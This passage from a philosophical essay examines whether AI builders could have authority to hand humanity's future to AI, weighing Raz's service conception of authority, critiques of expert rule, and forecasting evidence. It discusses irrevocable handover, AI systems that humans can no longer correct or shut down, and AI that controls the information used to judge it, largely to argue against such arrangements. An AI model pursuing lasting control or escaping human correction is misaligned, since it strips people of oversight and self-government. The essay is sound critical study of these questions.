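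His independence condition limits this account to matters where conforming to reason is more important than deciding for oneself. Most members don't mind who decides about water toys, but they would mind if the board chose their husbands and wives, even if it chose well. Placani notes that the board might also lack authority over a member for whom deciding about the toys was an important exercise of her autonomy.

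Finally, the member must be able to form a reliable belief that the board passes these tests. She can check whether boats come home undamaged and whether clubs without such boards have more accidents. A secret committee of brilliant harbour engineers would have no authority over her, however good its rules, because she couldn't find out that they were good.

On this theory, authority varies from person to person and from subject to subject. Hershovitz describes a doctor, Eboo, who has authority over Andy about which medicine to take because Andy knows nothing about medicine. Dave is also a doctor and knows slightly more than Eboo about his own illness, but his feelings about being ill could distort his judgement. If they do, Dave should follow Eboo. The same could be true of an engineer who knows more about AI than anyone else and has given his working life to it. (Raz can also explain why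 a surgeon may not operate on a man who refuses, since what happens to a person's own body is plausibly a matter for him to decide.)

Authority doesn't have to involve expertise. Someone has to settle which side of the road people drive on, and a government can do it without special knowledge. Its decision works if people follow it, and each driver has reason to do what the others do. Succession is different, because people who dread it don't come to want it more when others go along with it.

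### Help and the right to command

Suppose a woman is hopeless with money and would do much better if she did what her thrifty brother told her. She has good reason to follow his instructions without arguing. If she buys a caravan instead, she has been foolish, but it seems wrong to say that she has disobeyed him, or that he can demand an explanation. The moral philosopher Stephen Darwall raises this kind of objection against Raz. Practical authority includes a right to demand obedience, and Darwall denies that anyone gets that right just because other people would do better by following him. Kenneth Himma used a similar objection as the title of a 2007 article, *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right to Tell Me What to Do*.

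Raz can reply that the independence condition deals with many of these cases, since adults should usually run their own finances even if they run them badly. But some people don't care about deciding for themselves, and if the sister is one of them, her brother's right to command her still looks doubtful. Placani reports that by 2010 Raz was saying his conditions were not always enough and that other moral considerations might matter. That concession is sensible, but a builder who relies on Raz then has to show that nothing else is missing in his own case. If Darwall is right, people who ignored a builder's instruction to accept handover would at worst be making a mistake, and the builder could do little more than tell them so.

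Other critics complained that Raz had overlooked a special bond between rulers and the people they rule. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz considers whether this bond could come from consent, or from belonging to a community or identifying with it. He gives consent a small role. According to Hershovitz, who agrees with him here, Raz thinks consent to a government is binding only if the government also passes an independent test of legitimacy. Hershovitz compares consenting to a wicked government with promising to do something atrocious. The service conception is therefore stricter about handover than a purely democratic theory would be, because even a unanimous worldwide vote could fail to bind people to an AI that was going to govern badly.

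Hershovitz's own objection is that the normal justification thesis makes authority depend only on the content of decisions. That is fine for a guitar teacher, whose pupils don't care how she came by her exercises as long as they improve. In politics, however, how decisions are made matters a great deal. People reasonably doubt the legitimacy of a government that makes laws behind closed doors or excludes part of the population from voting, even if its laws are excellent. Hershovitz thinks the thesis also goes wrong in the opposite direction, since a fair vote may bind people to a law somewhat worse than they could have managed alone. A football team can bind its players by deciding together which tournament to enter, and he sees no reason why a political community couldn't bind its members in the same way.

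Raz partly agrees. He accepts that participation has value in itself, which "may justify putting up with some shortfall in other dimensions of performance". But he thinks democracy's legitimacy depends on reaching sound decisions, whereas Hershovitz considers them a secondary source of legitimacy. A defender of Raz might reply that people have reasons to decide things together, and that obeying a democratic government helps them conform to those reasons too. Hershovitz rejects this because the thesis could then absorb any rival theory that turned out to be true, and would no longer be a test of anything. He seems right, and if so, a builder can't answer a complaint about procedure by pointing to results, because even a correct decision about succession could wrong the people who had no part in it.

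### Builders, the AI and the automated state

Even if none of these objections succeeds, someone who claims authority over succession as a service still has to specify who provides it. Builders might direct people to accept an AI's rule, or the AI might direct people once it was ruling. The AI would need to be good at governing, while the builders would need to be good at judging whether people should give up control, to which system, and when. The builders could be poor at making that judgment even if the AI were excellent at governing.

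In October 2026, Scott Alexander argued that the state is a service provider and may be automated. This fits much of what governments do. Hershovitz notes that Raz saw authority as only part of government, since governments also own property, trade and employ people. If an AI paid a city's pensions more reliably than its clerks did, the city could use it without putting anyone under a new duty. Law-making is a different and more difficult case, but Raz's theory still gives Alexander's argument some help, because Raz would allow that service can support authority there too.

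The service view of authority gives AI's builders less of a claim. A water company that thinks it could supply a town better than its current supplier still has to win the contract from the town. If citizens are the state's customers, they have the power to change provider, and a company with a better product is only a bidder. Hershovitz would add that citizens are more than customers. In a democracy, law is also how people decide together what they may and may not do. Citizens would not have made an automated legislature's laws, even if those laws were better.

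The scope of the service also matters. In *AI*, Parekh (2026) names five visions of handing over control, including "President Claude", "Night Watchman" and "God". In political theory, a night-watchman state protects people from violence, theft and fraud and does little else. Raz's test applies subject by subject, so an AI might pass it on preventing violence and still have no authority over schools or the arts, and it would have to pass on every subject to have the authority of a god.

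### Reasons to yield

People already have many reasons that an AI could help them act on, such as wanting their children to live and their houses not to flood. If an AI gave better instructions about flood defences than any engineer, the dependence thesis would raise no difficulty. But hardly anyone's plans give them a reason to want humanity to lose control of its future, and succession would defeat nearly all of those plans if it meant extinction.

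The builder's best reply is that reasons in Raz's sense are not the same as people's plans. A drunk man has reason not to drive home, however much he wants to. Moral reasons apply to people whether they like it or not, and Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, builds his version of the service argument on them. People should do what morality requires as best they reasonably can. One way to do this is to follow someone with more reliable moral judgement, so they have reason to follow her. Suppose that AI successors would live far richer lives than humans do and be vastly more numerous. On many moral theories, everyone has some reason to help bring about a more valuable future. People who clung to human control would neglect that reason, and an expert who directed them to yield would help them act on it, even if they hated her for it.

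This does explain how replacement could be a service, which is otherwise hard to see. Anyone who thinks people should make sacrifices for distant strangers ought to take it seriously. But the normal justification thesis covers all of a person's reasons on the matter, and the reason to produce a more valuable future is only one of them. Zhou (2026) writes in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* that parents are right to put their children first, and humans right to put people first. If he is right even about the parents, a mother who obeyed the expert might be acting against a stronger reason. Most people also think morality permits them to refuse very large sacrifices. For example, giving a kidney to a stranger is admirable, but a hospital may not order anybody to do it.

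So besides claiming that the future would be better without humans in charge, the builder has to claim that this improvement outweighs loyalty, fairness and the wishes of everyone who doesn't want to be replaced, and that he judges this more reliably than the people he is directing. These further claims are claims to moral expertise, and training a large model doesn't obviously support them.

### A matter for humanity to decide

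Raz thought it would be illegitimate for a government to choose people's careers, even though some people would end up in better ones. If people should choose their own careers, it seems strange for them to have no say in whether humans keep directing the future in which they pursue those careers. A general handover would also cover everything the independence condition protects, because an AI with lasting control over humanity's future could take over people's friendships and vocations whenever it judged best.

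A builder can answer that no one person ever decided humanity's future, and that each person's share in the decision is so small that an expert who decides for her takes away very little. The independence condition does seem to concern choices that one person can make alone, such as careers and friendships.

But sharing a decision with many others doesn't make it worthless to the people who share it. A citizen of a large country has almost no chance of changing an election's result, but she still loses something important if a general cancels it. Hershovitz thinks that making decisions together can matter more than getting them right. If that is ever true, it may well be true of the choice of whether to keep making decisions together.

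The builder has a stronger argument from the stakes. Whether the independence condition is met depends on whether acting rightly matters more than deciding for oneself, and acting rightly matters more as the likely mistakes get worse. Hershovitz himself admits that democracy's drawbacks may sometimes outweigh its value. If humanity left to itself would probably destroy itself, survival could well matter more than self-government. But like the plea of emergency, this argument supports an authority to deal with the danger much better than it supports replacing humanity, which in its extreme form would not save the people whose survival was at stake.

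Between these cases, there may be no answer that people can recognise. Placani argues that someone may be unable to rank the value of acting more rightly against the value of deciding for herself, because the two have no common measure. A person with all the facts could think for a long time about how many extra years of life would make up for humanity no longer governing itself, and still not know. On Raz's theory, she would be unable to know whether the AI had authority over her, and so would not be justified in following it as an authority.

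### Recognising the expert

Placani has two further doubts about what people can know. First, Placani thinks the normal justification thesis can give people reason to act as if an authority were legitimate, but not knowledge that it is. Similarly, a walker lost in fog may follow a confident stranger without believing that the stranger knows the way. That is good enough when the walker can easily turn back. Second, "better conformity to reason" may be too vague to settle. If people under an AI's guidance were healthier and quarrelled less but had stopped attempting anything difficult, it is unclear whether they would be acting better or worse.

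Viehoff turns the problem of recognition into a complete argument against rule by experts. He grants that some people know better about politics. He also doesn't rely on Estlund's qualified acceptability requirement, so a builder who thinks that requirement is arbitrary still has to answer his argument.

Viehoff's premise is that an expert's authority compensates for people's unreliable judgment about some matter by letting them follow her orders instead. This works only if they can tell whose orders to follow. A man who can't tell good investments from bad ones, or good advisers from bad ones, gains nothing from a policy of obeying good advisers. Viehoff concludes that people must be better at identifying the expert than at judging the matter itself, and usually quite a bit better, because the expert makes mistakes too.

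To see why, suppose the man gets 60 per cent of hard questions right by himself, an expert gets 80 per cent right and a plausible impostor gets 20 per cent. If he picks the expert two times out of three, he will be right (2/3 × 80) + (1/3 × 20) = 60 per cent of the time, no better than he does alone. Obedience helps him only if he picks the expert more often than that. If the impostor were right more often, the man could choose wrongly more often and still benefit, so he has to choose most reliably where following the wrong person would be disastrous.

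Experts with political authority are harder to identify, for two reasons. Viehoff imagines a doctor on a plane who can't treat a passenger's heart attack himself, so he tells another passenger what to do. That passenger should obey, but the doctor needs only medical knowledge, because his orders are conditional on an existing duty to save the man. Governments usually give unconditional orders, such as telling parents to send their children to school. Authority to give such orders on the basis of expertise would require skill in weighing every relevant consideration, which means moral expertise. Political authority also has to cover most of a community. If everyone ought to obey some expert, but different people ought to obey different ones, nobody has authority over the community as a whole.

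A builder who explains how to shut down a faulty system safely may be like a doctor, since people already have reason to want it shut down. When he says that humanity should step aside, he is in the position of a government, because an order to accept succession is unconditional and covers everyone.

Viehoff points out that people can check a supposed moral expert's record only against their own considered moral judgement. A shoemaker's record is easier to check, because someone who could never make a shoe can still feel whether one fits. Viehoff allows one exception. If a friend's quick verdicts keep matching what you conclude later after long thought, you can sensibly rely on her when you have no time to think. People whose considered judgements differ will therefore pick different experts. A builder's enthusiasm for ending humanity will seem like bad judgement to someone who thinks that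 would be monstrous, and like wisdom to someone who longs for AI successors.

They might look instead at how she thinks. Viehoff argues that people with different moral views can agree that somebody is unbiased or reflective, but plenty of people are, so these qualities don't single anyone out. Rarer moral gifts might, but recognising them takes moral judgement, so people would disagree again.

Viehoff then considers whether people could benefit from obeying an expert without knowing that she is one. A child does this when it obeys its mother just because she is its mother. A society might likewise obey whoever had some visible feature that happened to go with wisdom. He thinks this would soon go wrong in politics. Power is attractive, so people would acquire the feature without the wisdom, and those who obeyed wouldn't notice because they had never known that the feature was a sign of wisdom.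 The rulers would have no incentive to correct them. The state can step in when parents fail, but normally nobody can step in when the state fails. A custom of obeying whichever company had the most capable model, or whichever model scored highest on some test of ethics, could go wrong in the same way, since companies would train their models to do well on the test.

All this relies on moral disagreement, and Viehoff acknowledges that his argument depends on facts about pluralistic societies that could change. An AI might seem able to change them. If a system could predict what each person would think about any moral question after long reflection, and was right far more often than the person's own first thoughts, everyone would have the evidence that justifies relying on a wise friend, and that evidence would favor the same adviser for everyone.

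But that evidence would come from the system telling different people different things. It would have earned the trust of a Catholic and an atheist by predicting where each one's reflection would lead. If it then told everybody to accept succession, people whose own reflection would lead them to reject it would no longer have that reason to trust the system. The order would bind everyone only if everyone would favour succession after enough thought. Zhou doubts that such agreement exists even within one person. He describes each human, group and AI as a coalition of wills competing for control, and argues that a permanent peace between them would create permanent losers who were right to reject it. He may exaggerate the conflict within a single mind, but disagreement between people is enough for Viehoff's argument.

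### Appointing an expert to office

Viehoff describes another way experts can come to hold power. An office can have authority for reasons unrelated to its holder's knowledge, for example because people need someone to coordinate them. If so, everyone is better off when a reliable person fills it, even if they can't tell that she is reliable. Voters and the designers of institutions may therefore take expertise into account, but experts still have no right to be appointed. Viehoff asks why, if an expert deserves recognition, it shouldn't be a Nobel Prize, a sum of money or a framed note of congratulations rather than an office.

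This seems to be the theory's best opening for handover. A country could create an office by fair procedures and appoint an AI to it, and people would have to obey the AI for the same reasons they had to obey its human predecessor. The builders would have no special role beyond giving evidence about what they had made. Viehoff also warns that, while voters who fill a post for four years can reasonably choose somebody suited to the problems of the day, people who write rules for decades or centuries should trust their own idea of reliability much less, because later problems may call for virtues that nobody now thinks to look for. An appointment meant to be permanent calls for more caution than any constitution so far.

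### When the authority is far abler than its subjects

People have always had to judge rulers who were about as clever as they were. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume this and run into trouble without it. Rost assesses a hypothetical superintelligence with limited governing powers against six requirements: legitimacy, accountability, the ability of humans to correct it or shut it down, freedom from domination, limits on its scope, and resilience. It fails structurally on four. Rost thinks better institutions could deal with the problems of scope and resilience. The remaining problems call for new theory, because citizens could not understand the reasons for the AI's decisions and would be permanently less capable than the system they were supposed to control. The safeguards would also weaken together, since all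 depend on the same human ability to oversee the AI.

As Rost recognises, Raz's conditions for authority are less demanding than most theorists'. People needn't understand an authority's reasoning as long as they can judge its record, which they could do even if it were far more capable than they are. Patients who don't know how a drug works can see that those who take it recover, and residents of a town would notice if its trains began to run on time. An AI could earn authority over many practical matters in this way, possibly quite soon.

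The record needed for a handover is harder to get. An AI would have built its record while humans could still overrule it, and nobody can observe in advance whether it would behave as well once they couldn't. Some of the consequences would take generations to appear, and by then the AI might control most of the information that people used to judge it. Children do benefit from the authority of parents whose reasons they can't follow, so a gap in understanding doesn't by itself rule out authority. But children grow up, and until then other adults can notice if the parents are cruel. If an AI were far abler than any human, only other AIs could play that role, and people would have to judge their reliability too.

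### Service that people cannot cancel

An order can have authority even if nobody can undo its effects. If a boat caught fire in the marina, the yacht club's board might tell members to sink it before the flames spread, and they should obey. A handover to an AI is different because it would take away people's means to stop obeying. The board has authority only while its rules help the members. If its judgement fails, they no longer have a duty to obey, and they can ignore the board or elect a new one. An AI that began to govern badly would also lose its authority, but it would keep its power over people. So the service conception can justify a duty to obey anyone only for as long as the service lasts.

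A builder might argue that the benefits of an irrevocable handover justify its permanence. Viehoff observes that when people can't tell an authority's good periods from its bad ones, and so can't stop obeying at the right moment, a policy of obedience is worth adopting if its effects are good on the whole. By that reasoning, an irrevocable handover could pass the test if the AI would do enough good over its entire reign. But the test is comparative, and a revocable arrangement would usually offer most of the same benefits with less risk. The builder would have to show that keeping the power to revoke was very dangerous, perhaps because a tyrant could seize the off switch or a panicking public could press it. That may be true, but it is the kind of claim people would find hardest to check, and they would have to check it before they gave up the power.

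Like Raz's theory, the fiduciary theories Rost describes tie authority to service. They treat the state as something like a trustee, whose beneficiaries don't need to have chosen her. Rost considers this the framework most open to AI in government, but even here the arrangement has to remain revocable.

The idea that authority can serve those who obey it remains coherent even if succession means their extinction. A commander who orders a rearguard to hold a bridge to the death may be serving his soldiers in Raz's sense, if they already have overriding reason to save the town behind them. They conform to that reason by obeying, even if they die. But an order to accept extinction would leave no humans to benefit. Its authority would depend entirely on whether people have a reason to produce a more valuable future without humans, whether that reason outweighs all their others, and whether they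 can tell that it does.

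## Whether technical expertise extends to questions of value

The arguments from knowledge and from service both depend on builders knowing better than other people whether AI should take humanity's place. The usual evidence is that builders understand AI, but understanding AI can mean knowing how to build it, forecasting what it will be able to do, predicting its effects on society, or judging which of those effects are worth having. One person can be very good at some of these and bad at others. A racing engine designer may have no idea how many people will die on the roads next year, and no special insight into whether a town centre should have cars in it.

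### Building, forecasting and predicting

The people who build AI clearly have technical expertise. On 8 September 2026, mathematicians at OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents under their direction had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns whether the standard equations for flowing fluids can break down. It was one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the agents took 88 hours, and another model took 17 more to put the proof into a form that a computer could check.

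Most experts had not expected this so soon. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of them how likely AI was to solve one of these problems, or help substantially, by 2030. The median answer was 20.4 per cent, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The experts had some excuse, because a solution counts only when the Clay Institute accepts it, at least two years after publication, so even a proof from 2026 could miss the deadline.

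A forecasting tournament held in 2022 offers a broader check on experts' skill. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the organisers' scoring of 38 of its questions. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6 per cent, and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in earlier tournaments, had given it 2.3 per cent. Across four measures of AI progress, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent, against the superforecasters' 9.7. The experts therefore predicted AI progress better, though they too underestimated it. Over all the subjects in the tournament, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

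Forecasters have done better over shorter periods. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for the best score on a set of extremely hard mathematics problems was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7. Their one large miss was on a test of hacking skill, where they guessed 20 percentage points too low. But the same forecasters did worse on questions about people. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that they underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. Those forecasts covered a single year, whereas a builder who recommends succession is predicting how whole societies would fare for generations.

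A good short-term forecasting record does not show whose long-term forecasts to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute hoped that it might, but found almost no correlation between how accurate people's forecasts had been by 2025 and how likely they thought various disasters were by 2100. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that nobody has a track record of predicting the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a very wide range of tasks. Nobody can therefore check how well calibrated the experts are.

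One explanation is that these predictions depend less on engineering than they seem to. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes over whether AI will transform society come mostly from different beliefs about history and technological change, such as whether progress speeds up indefinitely or levels off. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most influential AI researchers, who attributed his fears of catastrophe partly to being "mildly depressed". Events since have matched the predictions of people who expected rapid progress better than those of people who didn't. Still, someone could correctly predict how capable AI would become and have little idea how parliaments, churches or families would respond.

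Other people often know more about those subjects. *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (Hicks, 2023) gives the example of ACT UP, a group of AIDS activists who mostly lacked scientific training but became experts on the disease that was killing them and their friends. Public health officials were competent, but Hicks thinks they were untrustworthy because they didn't respond to what the activists told them. Likewise, an AI builder would be wise to ask nurses how an AI-run hospital would treat frightened patients.

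### How far the experts disagree

AI experts also give very different answers when asked about the future. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the forecasts of the panel described above came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from spring 2026, the median expert thought AGI would probably arrive this century. If it did, her best guess was 2050, with a one in four chance that it would come by 2039 and a one in four chance that it would come after 2065.

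Estimates of the danger vary even more. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked the panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. If AI could match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median estimate was 1 per cent by 2030, 5 per cent by 2050 and 10 per cent by 2100. If progress was slow, it was only 2 per cent by 2100. Three months later, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported a much higher estimate. The researcher meant within ten years, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. His estimate of the chance that everyone dies in the next decade is more than twice the panel's median estimate for a far smaller disaster by 2050, even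 assuming rapid progress.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts whose opinions fell into two clusters. Some see AI as a tool that people can control, think the risks are overstated, and expect to be able to switch off a system that misbehaves. Others see future AI as more like a new species, with drives of its own. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, and people in industry averaged 3.57. Field also asked when people should build AGI, from never to as fast as possible, and found little consensus within or between professions. Only a tenth of those he contacted replied, and about ten were safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship, so the averages are rough. Still, the differences show that much would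 depend on which experts had the final say.

Larger surveys don't produce one expert view either. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 4,000 researchers, taken in the summer of 2024. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54 per cent of them saw more benefits than risks in AI and 9 per cent saw more risks than benefits. The team's own account, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Responsible AI UK), reports that only 3 per cent named existential risk as their greatest worry. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports that more than half the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. The surveys asked different questions, so they don't prove that researchers changed their minds.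 A person can also think that AI will do more good than harm and still want its makers to slow down.

Fileva argues in *What Do Experts Know?* that when experts contradict each other, at most one side can have knowledge. An outsider can't tell which side, if any, has it, so she should treat each as having only an expert opinion. That opinion is still worth more than a stranger's guess if it stays within the expert's subject, but Fileva thinks many disputes between experts go beyond it. She cites a study by the economist Victor Fuchs, who found that economists broadly agreed about factual questions but split almost evenly on questions that involved values.

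### From what AI can do to what people should do

David Hume noticed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality would spend a while describing how things are and then, without explanation, begin to draw conclusions about how things ought to be. Someone who reasons from an AI's abilities to the case for handover makes the same jump:

1. This AI would run economies, hospitals and courts better than people do, as measured by wealth, survival and wrongful convictions.
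2. So people should give it lasting control.

The conclusion needs another premise, such as that people should give lasting control to whatever does best by those measures. Someone could accept every figure in line 1 and still reject this premise because they think self-government is worth some loss of wealth. More test results would only add to line 1. Hume's point doesn't make values a matter of taste. The missing premise might be true, and someone might know that it is, but knowing a great deal about the AI wouldn't be enough to establish it.

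Some philosophers think that facts alone can sometimes yield an "ought". John Searle argued in 1964 that if Jones promises to pay Smith five dollars, it follows that he ought to pay. But if Searle is right, it is because people have a practice of promising, in which saying certain words creates an obligation. People have no similar practice that obliges them to obey a person or machine that scores high enough on a test.

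Builders have a better reply that doesn't require them to disagree with Hume. Many value judgements depend on factual beliefs, and people may have to give up a judgement when the belief behind it is false. A father who thinks it would be wrong to vaccinate his daughter because he believes the vaccine causes autism should change his mind when a doctor shows him that it doesn't, even though the doctor has taught him nothing about ethics. Likewise, a voter might favour handover because she assumes that parliament could always switch the AI off. If an engineer explained that the system would run on machines in forty countries with no such switch, she ought to reconsider. Opinions about succession probably depend on many beliefs like hers, and experts who corrected them could change many minds, both for and against handover.

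But the engineer has only given the voter a fact, and she still decides what to make of it. If she knows all the facts and still favours handover, he has no factual error left to correct, though he can argue with her about values, as anyone can.

Raz offered a reason for going further and doing as the expert says. If an expert makes fewer mistakes than you do and you only give his opinion some extra weight, you will still overrule him sometimes, and in those cases you will go wrong as often as you always did. You would do better to follow him every time. Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, replies that this leaves people defenceless when an authority says something outrageous. She imagines a churchgoer who treats her pastor as an authority on morals. If he tells her that women are morally inferior to men, she has to set aside everything she knows to the contrary. Lackey would rather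 treat experts as advisers, whose opinions people weigh along with the rest of their evidence, so that the churchgoer could recognise the pastor's claim as nonsense.

A builder might object that some recommendations hardly need a value judgement. Fileva describes Vincent, who will die without a painless injection that has no side effects. No sane ranking of values puts avoiding the injection above staying alive, so his doctor's advice is about as reliable as her diagnosis. But Fileva points out that putting survival first is right because it is the only reasonable ranking, and it would be just as right if no doctor agreed.

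Succession is less like Vincent's injection than like Fileva's case of Ana, who has had cancer. Chemotherapy would cut the chance of its coming back by 10 per cent, but it would also make her sick, make her lose her hair and keep her off work for months at a bad point in her career. The same treatment might suit Sam, who is seventy-five, retired and already bald. The oncologist knows the risks and benefits far better than Ana does, but how much they matter depends on what she cares about. Fileva adds that this would still be true if every oncologist recommended the treatment. Psychiatrists once broadly agreed that homosexuality was a disorder, and their agreement came from the morals of the time as much as from medicine. Even if AI builders, who now disagree, all came to recommend succession, people would still need to ask how much of the recommendation came from engineering and how much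 from the builders' values.

### The same probability and opposite advice

Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that experts can't report facts without making value judgments. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want much better evidence that a medicine contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

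Suppose two engineers, Ruth and Omar, have studied an AI that some people want to put in lasting control. They agree it has a 2 per cent chance of governing terribly and a 98 per cent chance of governing well. Ruth thinks installing an AI that governs terribly would be 20 times as bad as turning away one that would have governed well, and Omar thinks it would be 100 times as bad.

| | Ruth | Omar |
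|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from handover | 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 | 0.02 × 100 = 2 |
| Expected loss from refusing | 0.98 × 1 = 0.98 | 0.98 × 1 = 0.98 |
| Advice | Hand over | Refuse |

If a bad handover is *k* times as bad as a mistaken refusal, handover has the lower expected loss only when the probability of disaster is below 1/(1 + *k*). That is about 4.8 per cent for Ruth and 1 per cent for Omar. Further tests might move their shared estimate of 2 per cent, but no test of the AI could show whether 20 or 100 was the right multiple. And if Ruth told the public that the system was safe enough while Omar said it wasn't, most listeners would assume that they disagreed about the engineering. (A third engineer might refuse to do the sum at all, because she thinks nobody may gamble with other people's self-government.)

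One remedy is for both of them to report the 2 per cent and leave the rest to everybody else. Richard Jeffrey recommended something like this in 1956, when he answered Rudner that a scientist's job is to assign probabilities to hypotheses, not to accept or reject them. This is good advice, and builders would remove a lot of confusion by following it. But Heather Douglas showed in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that value judgements come in earlier, before anybody has a probability to report. In research on whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, for example, pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which showed tumours. Counting the doubtful slides as cancer makes the chemical look more dangerous and risks needless regulation, while counting them as healthy risks people's lives.

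An engineer who tests an AI faces the same difficulty. If the system gives a false answer, he may not be able to tell whether it was deceiving him or was confused, and Ruth and Omar's 2 per cent could depend on hundreds of such decisions. In her later work, Douglas allows values to affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but not to replace the evidence. So the engineer may ask for another year of testing because the stakes are high, but he shouldn't report a lower risk because he wants AI successors. He can also publish the doubtful cases so that people with other values can judge them again.

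### Is anyone an expert on morals?

The argument for builders' authority still lacks a premise about value, and builders' own values may have affected the facts they report. They could supply that premise if they knew better than other people what is worth having. Lackey quotes the philosopher Michael Cholbi's definition of a moral expert as someone who "very reliably, though not necessarily infallibly, provides correct moral advice".

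Peter Singer argued in *Moral Experts* (1972) that moral expertise is possible. To work out what to do, a person has to collect the relevant facts, allow for her own bias and draw conclusions that follow. Somebody who knows the main moral concepts and arguments, and has plenty of time to think, should get this right more often than somebody who doesn't. Singer thought moral philosophers had these advantages, and that it would be surprising if they were no better than anyone else at reaching sound moral conclusions. This seems reasonable, since a hospital ethicist who has sat with three hundred families while they decided whether to turn off a ventilator has probably learned something that a family facing the question for the first time doesn't know.

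Even if moral experts exist, people would still have trouble recognising them, as Viehoff described. Sarah McGrath, whom Lackey also quotes, attributes this to the lack of an uncontroversial independent check. It is much easier to recognise someone who knows the debate. A scholar may have read everything written about abortion, and people on both sides can confirm that she describes their arguments fairly, but they can't tell from this whether her own view is right.

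In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested moral experts without needing to know the correct answers. A good judge shouldn't change her verdict because of something irrelevant, such as the order in which she hears two cases. They gave a series of short moral puzzles to 324 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 753 with graduate degrees in other subjects and 1,389 people outside academic life. In some of the puzzles, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone acts. In one version, someone diverts the trolley onto a side track, where it kills one person. In another, someone pushes a man into its path. People who judge the push first are more likely to rate both acts the same.

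The order in which the philosophers saw the puzzles affected their answers about as much as it affected everyone else's. Schwitzgebel and Cushman then asked the philosophers about general principles, including the doctrine of double effect, which treats harming someone as a means to an end as worse than harming them as a side effect. The order of the puzzles also substantially affected whether they endorsed these principles. This is more worrying than the effect on their answers to the puzzles, since philosophers are supposed to use principles to correct their first reactions. Some of them may have been choosing principles to fit the answers they had just given.

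In a follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether philosophers would be less biased if they took more time to answer. They made some participants pause and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case, but this made no difference. Philosophers who said they were experts on these problems were no less biased, and neither were those who said they already had settled opinions. Like other academics, philosophers also answered differently depending on whether a choice about a deadly disease was described in terms of lives saved or lives lost.

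Singer's argument survives this, though in a weaker form. He was thinking of people who work on a question for months, and a pause in an online questionnaire is not much of a substitute. Stable opinions aren't necessarily good ones either, as anyone who has argued with a fanatic knows. But the experiments do count against giving special weight to a philosopher's quick verdict, or treating a philosophy degree as proof of sound moral judgement. (AI experts have a similar weakness. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that their forecasts change substantially with the wording of the question.)

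### Whether builders would be the experts

AI builders have more trouble than philosophers in showing that they are moral experts. By Singer's standard, a moral expert needs relevant facts, familiarity with moral arguments, and time. Builders know a lot of facts about AI, but it is much less clear whether they know the moral arguments. Field asked his respondents about coherent extrapolated volition, a well-known proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Of those who answered, 77 per cent had at most heard of it, and a third had at most heard of the alignment problem. Most respondents were academics and only about one in six worked in industry, so this is weak evidence about builders. A person can also be wise without knowing the jargon. But if builders do have unusual moral insight, they didn't get it from learning to train models,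 and companies don't hire engineers for it.

A company could hire moral philosophers, and that might improve its decisions. But it would then rely on their expertise, which outsiders would find just as hard to confirm. Outsiders would also wonder how the company had chosen these philosophers, since able philosophers can be found on every side of the question.

The best case for builders comes from Singer's requirement of time. A few people who work on AI have been thinking about succession for twenty years or more, while most people have barely considered it. It would be foolish not to listen to these experts. But they have reached opposite conclusions, so an outsider who wanted to defer to them could decide which ones were right only by judging their arguments for herself. In June 1945, Robert Oppenheimer and three other leading physicists on the atomic bomb project told the US government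 that they had no special competence in the political and social problems the bomb would create.

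## The Trinity test: who may accept a small risk of ending the world

A month after Oppenheimer and his three colleagues said they had no special competence in politics, their project set off the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test, in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. At least three of the four knew that another physicist had once feared such an explosion might set the whole atmosphere on fire. That would have killed everyone on Earth, about 2.3 billion people, most of whom had never heard of the project. A few people who understood the danger better than anyone else went ahead on behalf of everyone. Their decision raises the same question about authority as succession does, even though nothing would have taken humanity's place.

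### From Teller's question to Fermi's bets

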